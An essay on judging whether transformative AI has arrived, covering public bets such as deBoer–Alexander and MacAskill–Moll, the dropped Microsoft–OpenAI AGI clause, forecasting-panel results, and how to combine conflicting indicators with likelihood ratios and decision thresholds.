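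Someone who risks $1,000 to win $2,000 breaks even on average if their chance of winning is one in three. If both people are betting to make money, the one risking $1,000 thinks the chance is higher than that and the other thinks it is lower.

### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered Scott Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would still be basically "normal" three years later. DeBoer doubts that AI will change much soon, while Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*. The opening of the offer, quoted by a reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, sets the settlement date as 14 February 2029. If both sides staked the same amount, each would break even with a 50% chance of winning.

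In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes deBoer's reasons for choosing economic measures. DeBoer argued that people largely agree on how to measure unemployment or GDP, whereas terms such as AGI "aren't scientifically defined", so people can keep changing the criteria. He also argued that if AI were as powerful as its promoters claim, the changes should be obvious in the economic data.

DeBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held. The table shows seven, and the full list is in *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a question on Manifold, a site where people trade forecasts for play money.

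| Measure | DeBoer would lose if it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | was above 18% | 4.0% in November 2026 |
| Professional and business services jobs | fell by more than 35% | Fell by roughly 9% in the recession that began in 2007 |
| Jobs for software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, combined | fell by more than 45% | All white-collar jobs: down about 0.6% a year since April 2023 |
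| Jobs in any single occupational category | fell by 50% or more | |
| Labour productivity | grew by more than 8% in a year, or 20% in three | 2.4% over the past year |
| Real GDP | rose by more than 35% or fell by more than 30% | A 35% rise in three years is 10.5% a year |
| S&P 500 share index | rose by more than 225% or fell by more than 60% | Fell by 57% between 2007 and 2009 |

Most of these limits are so wide that only an upheaval would break them. DeBoer would still win if unemployment reached 17% and a third of professional jobs disappeared. In what appears to be his own comment on Kling's post, he defended the 18% unemployment limit by pointing out that unemployment had reached 15% five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to set thresholds that no other kind of catastrophe would cross.

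The limit on occupational categories may be too narrow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into 22 broad groups and more than 800 detailed occupations, and commenters on Manifold disagreed about which deBoer meant. If each category had a one-in-a-thousand chance of halving within three years for some ordinary reason, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would halve is about 2% with 22 groups and 55% with 800 occupations. Reclassification could also halve a category on paper. One commenter noted that employment in healthcare support grew by 88% between 2014 and 2024, against an official projection of 23%. Part of that growth came from the government moving personal care aides into the group in 2018, which shrank their previous group.

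On a companion question about the separate conditions, Manifold traders gave the occupational limit a 71% chance of holding, the productivity limit 78%, and the limit on the five professions 85%. They gave deBoer a 60% chance of winning the whole bet, since the conditions would tend to fail together.

Alexander turned down the three-year version. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply, in which he put his median date for AGI in the early 2030s and allowed a few more years for such large economic effects. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." DeBoer saw this as a retreat. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarises an interview in which he accused AI's promoters of making extravagant claims and falling back on modest ones when challenged. He and Alexander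 had not agreed on a bet.

The accusation doesn't fit Alexander's published views. The estimates in *My AI Opinions* imply less than a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work by February 2029, and about a 20% chance by 2036 if we spread the probability evenly between the dates he gave. So even the longer bet would have been a poor one for him at equal stakes, unless an easier limit, such as the one on productivity, was crossed first.

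Kling gave deBoer a 60% chance of winning but expected many or all of the limits to break within six or eight years. If the economy were normal in 2029, neither Kling nor Alexander would have much reason to change his mind about AI.

### Where the two sides disagree most

A bet is more useful when its threshold is one that the two sides expect to be crossed with very different probabilities. If they bet at odds midway between those probabilities, each side expects to gain

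expected gain = total stakes × (believer's probability − sceptic's probability) / 2

The table applies this to a bet with total stakes of $10,000. The probabilities are invented.

| Fall in white-collar jobs by 2030 | Believer's probability | Sceptic's probability | Expected gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 60% | 35% | $1,250 |
| At least 10% | 45% | 8% | $1,850 |
| At least 35% | 6% | 1% | $250 |

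These two people have little to bet about at 35%, because both expect the threshold to hold. They disagree less at 5% than at 10%, because the sceptic thinks a recession might be enough to cross the lower threshold.

In the Astral Codex Ten comments on *My AI Opinions*, one reader first suggested betting at 3 to 1 on a 5% fall in knowledge-work employment by the end of 2027, then decided that 10% by 2030 was more reasonable. Odds of 3 to 1 break even at a probability of 25%, which matches Alexander's chance of AGI by 2027 but doesn't account for the delay between AGI arriving and employment falling.

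### Growth of 15% in a year

In August 2026 two groups agreed on a much larger bet. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that real US GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. At these stakes, both sides break even if the probability of such growth is 20%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the disagreement genuine and important, and sides with Moll.

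*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out terms that deal with several ways the number could mislead. The most important clause, which covers recoveries from recessions, compares each quarter's GDP per person with the highest level reached at any time until a year before, not just with the same quarter of the previous year. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 in a depression and was back at 100 a year later, annual growth would be 17.6%, but growth under the bet's rule would be zero. Something like this happened after the pandemic, when American GDP in the second quarter of 2021 was about 12% higher than a year before but hardly above its previous peak.

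The bet uses the official BEA series, and MacAskill's side wins as soon as any release shows growth above 15.5%. If the figure is between 14.5% and 15.5%, both sides wait for BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Revisions published after the bet is settled don't change the result. The half-point margin looks sensible, since November's revision changed estimated third-quarter output by only about 0.2%. The rule slightly favours MacAskill's side, because it can win on a single high reading.

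Only humans count as population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems, because counting millions of AI workers as people could make output per person fall during a boom.

Moll's side could still win however much AI had changed life, because goods that get cheaper count for less in measured growth, which could keep it below 15%. The threshold would also give little warning. In the earlier model where AI output triples every year, growth passes 15% only one to two years before AI produces as much as people do.

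### Bets that other events could decide

The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky made a bet that doesn't rely on official statistics. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky would break even on average if his chance of winning were about 17%.

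World output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, but the acceleration could come late. If output grew by 3% a year until 2039 and 25% a year from 2040, it would be almost five times its 2024 level by the end of 2044. Karnofsky thinks his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history, so ordinary growth is unlikely to quadruple output. He wanted to cover an AI catastrophe as well as a boom, but the lower threshold is less closely tied to AI because a nuclear war could also halve world output.

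Caplan has to count output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". If autonomous AI systems were building things in space that no person bought or used, official statistics might leave those things out, but Caplan would include them. But someone has to estimate such production, and Caplan, who judges the bet, would lose $5,000 if the threshold were crossed. Karnofsky trusts him to be fair, but few strangers would accept these terms.

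*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a bet on average US unemployment in 2027. If it is above 8%, Vasco Grilo will give $2,000 to a cause that Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim will give $1,000 to a cause that Grilo chooses. Manheim breaks even on average if the probability of unemployment above 8% is one in three.

Manheim could easily win this bet because of an ordinary recession. Average unemployment exceeded 8% in eight calendar years between 1948 and 2025, including every year from 2009 to 2012, and AI was not the cause in any of them. Manheim made the bet partly because he expected AI to advance quickly and partly because he was pessimistic about American economic policy, so a win for him would be weak evidence about AI. To win, he needs unemployment in 2027 to average about twice the latest rate.

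Adding a requirement based on the MacAskill–Moll clause, that GDP per person be at least 5% above its previous peak, would have excluded all eight of those years. It would also exclude mass unemployment caused by AI if growth stayed slow, but that case would be very hard to tell from a recession anyway.

Manheim considered the odds close to fair and bet mainly to put his views on record. A commenter, Dan Keys, objected that people who bet at odds they consider roughly fair give up the profit and much of the information that a bet provides when both sides expect a large gain. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher, agreed and thought 3 to 1 or better would have been closer to the midpoint between the two men's views.

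In the same discussion Kwa mentioned a threshold that divides people far more sharply, a 25% rise in world energy consumption within one year before 2035. Kwa put the median probability estimate at 30% among AI experts and below 1% among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By the formula above, each side could expect to gain about 15% of the total stakes. No ordinary boom produces such a rise, and energy use would also reflect production by AI systems that wasn't counted in GDP. But AI could transform office work without using enough power to reach the threshold. Grilo suggested stakes of $12,000 against $4,000, which would break even at a probability of 25%, but Kwa didn't want to bet a large sum.

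### Winnings that come too late

Winnings from bets on AI, like those from trades against long-term bonds, may arrive too late to matter. The MacAskill–Moll bet adjusts its payments for inflation, but not for how much richer the winner has become. Suppose real incomes have doubled when MacAskill's side wins, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Winning $4 is then worth only as much as winning $2 would be without the income growth, which raises the break-even probability from 20% to 33%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, which might have little time left to use them.

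Recession bets work the other way. Manheim pointed out that money would be worth more to him if he was right.

One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 50% chance of catastrophe. But if he could earn 3% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $147 by 2030, and he would break even at about 27%. He can spend the money before any catastrophe, but the bet is partly a loan, so the stakes alone don't show what probability he was betting on. The sceptic also has to trust the other person to repay years later.

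### Questions about ability

Questions about what AI can do can be settled without waiting for economic effects, but their tests can become outdated. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus when a single system would pass four tests. The system has to convince judges that it is human, to the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics part of an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. In December 2025 the forecasters' estimate was 31 October 2027, according to the background to a question on Manifold.

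The Loebner Prize last ran in 2019, so someone would have to recreate its test or judge what would have won. The question also requires one system to pass all four tests, so it could stay open even after a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, if nobody had tried that model on the video game under the right conditions.

A stricter Metaculus question requires, among other things, that a system pass a longer and more adversarial conversation test, score highly on two older benchmarks, and assemble a complicated model car with a robot. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded the question's estimate as September 2032. The model car makes the date depend on robotics, which Alexander's definition of AGI leaves out. Even so, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question will not be general enough for the market's author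 to call it AGI, though only seven people had traded on it.

Traders on Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #9* bet on how long people will go on working as software engineers after AI has solved the hardest programming benchmarks of 2025. The gap starts when one model passes all the chosen benchmarks and ends when companies no longer hire people to do software engineering as it existed in 2025. The expected gap was 8.1 years, with a 45% chance of more than ten. These figures came from five traders, and the probabilities for the separate years were nearly equal, so they are hardly evidence of how long the gap will be.

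The forecast's rules allow a different version of SWE-bench to replace the original if it becomes popular, but OpenAI recommended one such replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation within months. The gap also closes if all software engineers keep their jobs but manage AI systems instead of writing code, so a short gap would not imply job losses.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

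In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at least equal to those of Nobel prize winners in most disciplines. Ryan Greenblatt turned this into a checkable prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. On Greenblatt's reading, powerful AI should be able to do three kinds of work with virtually no human help:

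- AI research and development, at least as fast as people could do it.
- The remote work in scientific research at most companies and laboratories, in most of the relevant fields.
- The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

AI would not have to do all this work at once, because there might not be enough computers. Greenblatt would consider the prediction clearly false if AI was obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027. If AI could automate its own research but not most office jobs, people could still argue about the result. Staff at AI companies should be able to judge fairly easily whether AI has automated their research, but outsiders may not have access to the strongest models.

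Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance. Anthropic had not stated a probability, so Greenblatt assumed that "we expect" meant about 50%. An observer who initially gave the two forecasts equal weight should raise the weight on Anthropic's to 89% (50/56) if the prediction came true. If it failed, that weight should fall only to 35% (50/144), because an event with a 50% chance often doesn't happen.

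To avoid waiting until 2027, Greenblatt worked out what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right and progress was reasonably smooth.

| Date | What AI should be able to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Make research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Make them almost 3 times as fast, and usually complete tasks that take an engineer two weeks |
| September 2026 | Make them about 5 times as fast, and usually complete tasks that take many months |
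| December 2026 | Fully or virtually fully automate research engineering |
| February 2027 | Fully or virtually fully automate AI research and development |

Events in 2026 came closer to this timeline than Greenblatt expected. He doubted it mainly because METR's trend implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours in May. The 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic employees informally reported would, if accurate, exceed the September milestone. The models' failure to meet Epoch's standard for employees is evidence against the timeline, but Epoch's tasks are not mainly engineering, so the failure is more relevant to the February milestone than to the December one.

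### The clause that Microsoft and OpenAI dropped

Microsoft and OpenAI used AGI as a threshold in a contract worth billions of dollars. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the AGI clause changed from 2019.

| Date | How the companies would decide that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter: systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's rights covered technology developed before AGI |
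| 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent panel of experts verifies it | OpenAI's revenue payments and some of Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| April 2026 | No decision needed | Nothing: payments run until 2030 and the licence until 2032 |

The early arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI too soon. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would make that decision too early (Fortune, 2025).

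The profit test, which a press report revealed in December 2024, was harder to abuse but had little to do with general intelligence. Apple earns around $100 billion a year, mostly from phones and services, while competition could keep the profits from real AGI low. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The contract required only that the systems be able to generate the profits, so the companies might also have had to argue about future profits.

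Under the expert panel that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, but the announcement didn't give the panel a definition to apply. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Quartz (2026). If that rate applies to all of OpenAI's revenue, a verdict of AGI would have saved the company around $10 billion a year at its current run rate of about $50 billion.

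Six months later the companies removed the condition. Microsoft (2026) stated that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. In September, OpenAI's president said he personally thought AGI had arrived, but by then the payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had.

Two companies with expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake thus replaced an AGI threshold with calendar dates. This suggests that they saw little benefit in keeping the threshold. It doesn't necessarily mean they found the threshold impossible to define, because the new agreement also settled other matters, such as which cloud companies could sell OpenAI's products.

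Some such contracts may still refer to AGI. During negotiations over Amazon's investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI, The Standard carried a report that $35 billion might depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. According to GeekWire, Amazon's later filings confirm that a public offering could force Amazon to buy the remaining shares in the deal. So could a separate milestone, but Amazon redacted its definition. Mentat quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denying that the milestone was AGI: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

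## How should indicators that disagree be read together?

Most bets and contracts depend on a few chosen numbers, but a forecaster who follows many has to reconcile numbers that conflict. As of December 2026, AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, and it scores above 90% on tests that looked hard two years ago. Yet the American economy grew by about 2.2% over the past year, and unemployment is 4.0%.

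### Three explanations for high scores and ordinary growth

The indicators may disagree because AI can already do most knowledge work but **firms are slow to adopt it**. If so, the few firms that have reorganised around AI should be far more productive than their competitors, and existing models should become more useful without further training. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) offers some support for this. It predicted that fairly simple changes to scaffolding would make AI significantly more useful than the tools most people had. But slow adoption can't explain failures at an organisation that is trying hard to adopt AI, such as Epoch, where no model met the standard for employees. The explanation would also be weaker if AI use spread to a third of all working hours and the heaviest users produced hardly more per hour than before.

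**Inflated scores.** The tests may exaggerate what AI can do. If so, scores should fall sharply on new tasks that developers have never seen, and many customers should stop paying after trying the product. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and its successor found some inflation of this kind. But models can't have memorised proofs that nobody had written, and customers are paying OpenAI and Anthropic about $131 billion a year. This explanation would be hard to defend if models did as well on new, private tasks as on public ones when graded by people who didn't know who had produced the work.

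**Human bottlenecks.** AI may be superhuman at some tasks while people still have to do the others. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much this limits the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of working time that AI takes over, and k is how many times faster AI makes that part. If AI takes over half of a job and does it ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. Raising k to 1,000 only brings the overall speed-up to just under 2. But if AI takes over 90% of the job and k is still 10, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. AI could therefore get much better at what it already does well and have little further effect on growth.

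In this case, firms should have far more code, drafts and designs than finished products, and their staff should spend more of the day checking and deciding. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code fits this, as does Greenblatt's finding that time horizons are much longer on software tasks that are easy to verify. If AI also learned to do the work that is hard to check and growth still stayed ordinary, this explanation would fail and slow spread would be the better one.

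Human bottlenecks, slow spread and inflated scores can all be part of the explanation, but human bottlenecks explain the most. Unlike slow spread, they account for the Riemann proof and the failed office tasks appearing in the same month. Slow spread probably contributes too, since most firms have hardly begun to reorganise. Inflated scores matter mainly for the last few points on particular tests.

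### Working through an update

An observer can combine indicators by multiplying the odds that transformative AI has arrived by each indicator's likelihood ratio in turn. The inputs below are illustrative rather than measured.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs arrived within the past two years. The top model then scores above 90% on a coding benchmark, a result that had a likelihood ratio of 1.65 (99/60) in the earlier example.

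The other indicator is a 10% fall in professional employment within two years while output in the same industries grows. Suppose the chance of this is 20% if AGI has arrived, because firms adopt slowly, and 1% if it has not. Observing it then has a likelihood ratio of 20, and not observing it has a ratio of 80/99, or about 0.81.

- High score, no fall: 1/9 × 1.65 × 0.81 = 0.148, a probability of 13%.
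- High score and a fall: 1/9 × 1.65 × 20 = 3.67, a probability of 79%.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | High score, no fall | High score and a fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 79% |
| Starting belief of 2% | 3% | 40% |
| Starting belief of 30% | 36% | 93% |
| Top models score above 90% whether or not AGI has arrived | 8% | 69% |
| 60% chance of a fall if AGI has arrived | 7% | 92% |
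| 7% chance of a fall if AGI has not arrived | 14% | 34% |

In late 2026, the score is high and there has been no fall. In every row, this combination leaves the observer close to the starting belief, so people who disagreed about AGI beforehand will go on disagreeing.

How strongly a fall in employment suggests AGI depends heavily on how often such a fall would happen without AGI, and the historical record is too short to confirm a rate as low as 1%. American payroll statistics go back to 1939, which gives about 43 separate two-year periods. Even if none of them contained such a fall, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

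An indicator is also of little use if it will probably never move, even if a move would be strong evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, ranks indicators by their "value of information". This depends on how likely each possible result is and how far it would change someone's mind. After the high score in the example, the observer thinks there is only a 4% chance that employment will fall, so the employment figures would change the observer's belief by about 5 percentage points on average.

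AGI would pass a test made up of private tasks from ten unrelated employers 90% of the time, and weaker AI would pass it 10% of the time. The result would change the observer's belief by an average of about 21 percentage points, so paying for that test would be better than waiting for the job figures.

The institute used this idea to find indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It interviewed 24 people, turned their answers into 75 questions and had eight forecasters rate them. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. That figure is rough because there were only eight raters, and the ranking would be different for AGI. But the result suggests that the indicators people enjoy forecasting are often not the most informative.

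### Why 17 conditions can count as five

Scores on ten coding benchmarks are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because the same models, trained on much the same public code, produce all of them. Suppose the top model passes all ten benchmarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.65. Multiplying the ratios would be a serious mistake, since the product is about 150, which would raise the observer's probability from 10% to 94%.

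The ratio for each new indicator has to allow for the indicators already counted. A model that has passed one coding benchmark might have a 99% chance of passing the next if AGI has arrived and a 95% chance if it has not. The second pass would have a ratio of only 1.04.

Freddie deBoer's offer to bet on a normal economy shows how large the effect can be. He wins only if all 17 conditions hold. If each had an independent 90% chance, he would have a 17% chance of winning. Multiplying the separate probabilities that Manifold traders gave the conditions in April 2026 gives about 8%. But in February, Manifold traders gave him a 61% chance of winning the whole bet.

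These prices are compatible if the conditions tend to fail together. The chance that all 17 hold can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one holds. Those chances were 61% and 71%, which are not far apart. Five independent conditions at 90% each would have about the same chance of all holding (59%). So if GDP, share prices and unemployment all broke deBoer's limits in the same year, a forecaster should treat this as one upheaval rather than three separate signs of AGI, and then find out whether AI caused it.

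As a safeguard, a forecaster can group indicators by what could make them wrong, then choose one ratio for each group. For example, coding benchmarks share the risk of contamination, while employment, output and share prices can all fall in a recession.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) takes a weighted average instead of multiplying. It uses three methods to estimate when AI will automate coding, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. Each author chooses how much weight to give each method. The average can't be more extreme than the individual estimates, even when they agree, but if all three share an error, the average will have it too.

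### Newman's signs, two years later

In January 2025, Newman described a slow and a fast path to AGI so that people could tell which one the world was on. On the slow path, AI in 2035 is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, and the world overall has not changed drastically. On the fast path, AI does most of the work of improving AI. Even on that path, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

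One of Newman's tests was FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The top score reached 94% in September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table compares the main signs with what had happened by December.

| Sign | Slow path | Fast path | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Impressive scores, unreliable in use | Clearly superhuman scores | Fast |
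| Work without clear right answers | Little improvement | Training methods carry over to it | Closer to slow |
| Agents | Mostly disappointing until after 2030 | Wide use from 2026 | Fast in software, mixed elsewhere |
| Adoption | Uneven | Spreads well beyond enthusiasts | In between: many people use AI, but for few of their working hours |
| Larger models | Modest gains | A broad advance, preferably by the end of 2025 | Fast, but some months late |
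| Spending on data centres | A possible pullback | Geometric growth | Fast |
| AI's effect on AI research | Researchers get about twice as much done | Gains compound | Probably fast |

The last row is easy to misread because Newman's factor of two applies to how much researchers get done, whereas the doubling METR found at Anthropic was in how fast the models improved. Cotra estimates that doubling the speed of improvement might take ten times as much research work.

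The table leaves out the yearly breakthroughs that Newman expected on the fast path. Outsiders can't count them reliably, since companies keep many of their methods secret.

Most rows match the fast path, but they are not independent evidence for it. Spending buys computing power, which companies use to train larger models, which then do better at mathematics. AI's performance on work without clear right answers is more informative about AGI than any of these indicators, and it has fallen furthest behind the fast path.

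That gap doesn't rule out the fast path, because Newman expected an "awkward intermediate period" on the way, when AI would be far better than people at self-contained mathematics and coding problems but still weak at things like setting a research agenda. This describes December 2026 well. The slow path's forecasts for investment and agents now look wrong, but its central claim, that AI would improve mainly on self-contained problems, looks much more accurate.

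### What panels of forecasters add

A panel that forecasts many indicators at once can show which of them are worth watching. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists forecast the same figures for a world where AI is a capable assistant by 2030 (slow progress) and for one where it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks (rapid progress). These were their median forecasts for 2030:

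| Indicator | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, five-year average | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Share of working hours in which people use generative AI | 8.0% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 7.4% |

Growth barely distinguishes the two scenarios, because the economists were so unsure about growth in each. About 95% of the variance in their growth forecasts for 2030 came from uncertainty and disagreement within each scenario, and only 5% from differences between scenarios.

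We can estimate a likelihood ratio by treating the economists' forecasts as bell curves. The curve for rapid progress is centred on 3.4% growth, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and the curve for the other scenarios is centred on about 2.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Five years of 2.2% growth would lower that to about 9%. Five years of 5% growth would greatly surprise most of them, but would raise it only to about 32%.

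Working hours and electricity use look more promising because they differ threefold between the scenarios, but we would need the spread of those forecasts to calculate a ratio. Both measure how much people use AI, so they would miss a very capable system that few people had adopted.

Panels have also been too cautious about AI's abilities. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

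Forecasts about mathematics were further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, around 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a Millennium problem being solved that year.

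Some AI abilities arrived earlier than forecasters expected, but most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. It is therefore reasonable to move a panel's dates for new abilities earlier without making the same adjustment to its growth forecasts. How much earlier is hard to judge, because a single stretch of unexpectedly fast progress could have caused all of the misses.

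LEAP's members also vote on whether AGI has arrived, so the decision doesn't rely on a benchmark. To count as AGI, an AI has to be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened by 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

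A panel's vote can't saturate as a benchmark can, and it is less arbitrary than relying on one person. For example, a question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the forecast probability of this as 1% from superforecasters and 9% from experts. A panel may still vote late if its members wait for the same economic statistics as everyone else.

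Forecasts of votes are also easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction for this reason. A panellist who is certain that 60% of colleagues will choose "slow progress" is giving it a 100% chance of winning the vote, not a 60% chance.

Alexander also points out that a conditional forecast doesn't isolate a cause. Growth might be higher in worlds with rapid AI progress partly because those worlds are also more peaceful. This is a serious problem for a government that wants to know what AI itself will do to growth, but it hardly affects the detection of AGI, because a likelihood ratio depends only on the probability of a reading in each kind of world.

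### Which users need which signs?

How sure someone needs to be before acting depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. If acting correctly costs nothing extra, it makes sense to act when

probability of arrival > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a safety regulator is deciding whether to send inspectors into AI companies, and failing to notice that transformative AI has arrived would be 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. The regulator should send inspectors if the probability that it has arrived is above about 5%. A finance ministry might be deciding whether to replace taxes on wages with taxes on capital. If doing this needlessly would cause three times as much harm as doing it late, the ministry should wait until the probability is above 75%.

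In the worked example, a high score with no fall in employment gave a 13% probability of AGI. At that probability, the regulator should act and the ministry should wait, even though they agree about the evidence. A fall in employment would raise the probability to 79%, just enough for the ministry to act, but only if the chance of such a fall without AGI is as low as 1%. If that chance were 7%, the probability of AGI would be 34%, and the ministry should keep waiting.

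The regulator therefore needs early signs, such as faster AI research inside the companies and results on new, private tests. It can tolerate false alarms as long as its first steps are cheap and easy to reverse. The ministry can wait for annual job figures that statisticians have checked against tax records and for several years of productivity data.

Both should write their rules before the readings come in, because opinion swings widely. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short forecasts for AGI became popular in early 2025, lost favour later that year and returned in early 2026, while AI itself improved steadily. The two rules might look like this:

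| Part of the rule | Safety regulator | Finance ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The best model passes half of 200 new, private tasks from ten employers, or a company's research speed doubles | Professional employment falls 10% in two years while output in the same industries grows |
| Confirmation | One repeat within a month | The annual correction to the job figures |
| Action | Inspect the companies and require weekly reports | Put prepared tax changes to parliament |
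| If the data are missing | Treat the threshold as crossed | Treat the threshold as not crossed |

A precisely worded question can still exclude the kind of event that people had in mind. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A regulator could reduce this risk by testing its wording against a dozen imagined events and naming someone to rule on borderline cases.

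The regulator's rule also has to cover what happens when its test wears out, for example in these steps:

1. Retire the test when its top score comes within five points of the highest score that competent people can reach, or when an audit finds that more than 5% of its tasks are faulty.
2. Have outside evaluators choose a successor before anyone has seen how models score on it.
3. Run both tests on the same models for six months, leaving out any model that shows signs of having memorised answers to the old one.
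4. Set the new threshold at the score of the models that only just reached the old one. If models that passed 50% of the old tasks pass 20% of the new ones, the new threshold is 20%.

If the successor isn't ready in time, the row on missing data applies, and the regulator has to send its inspectors.
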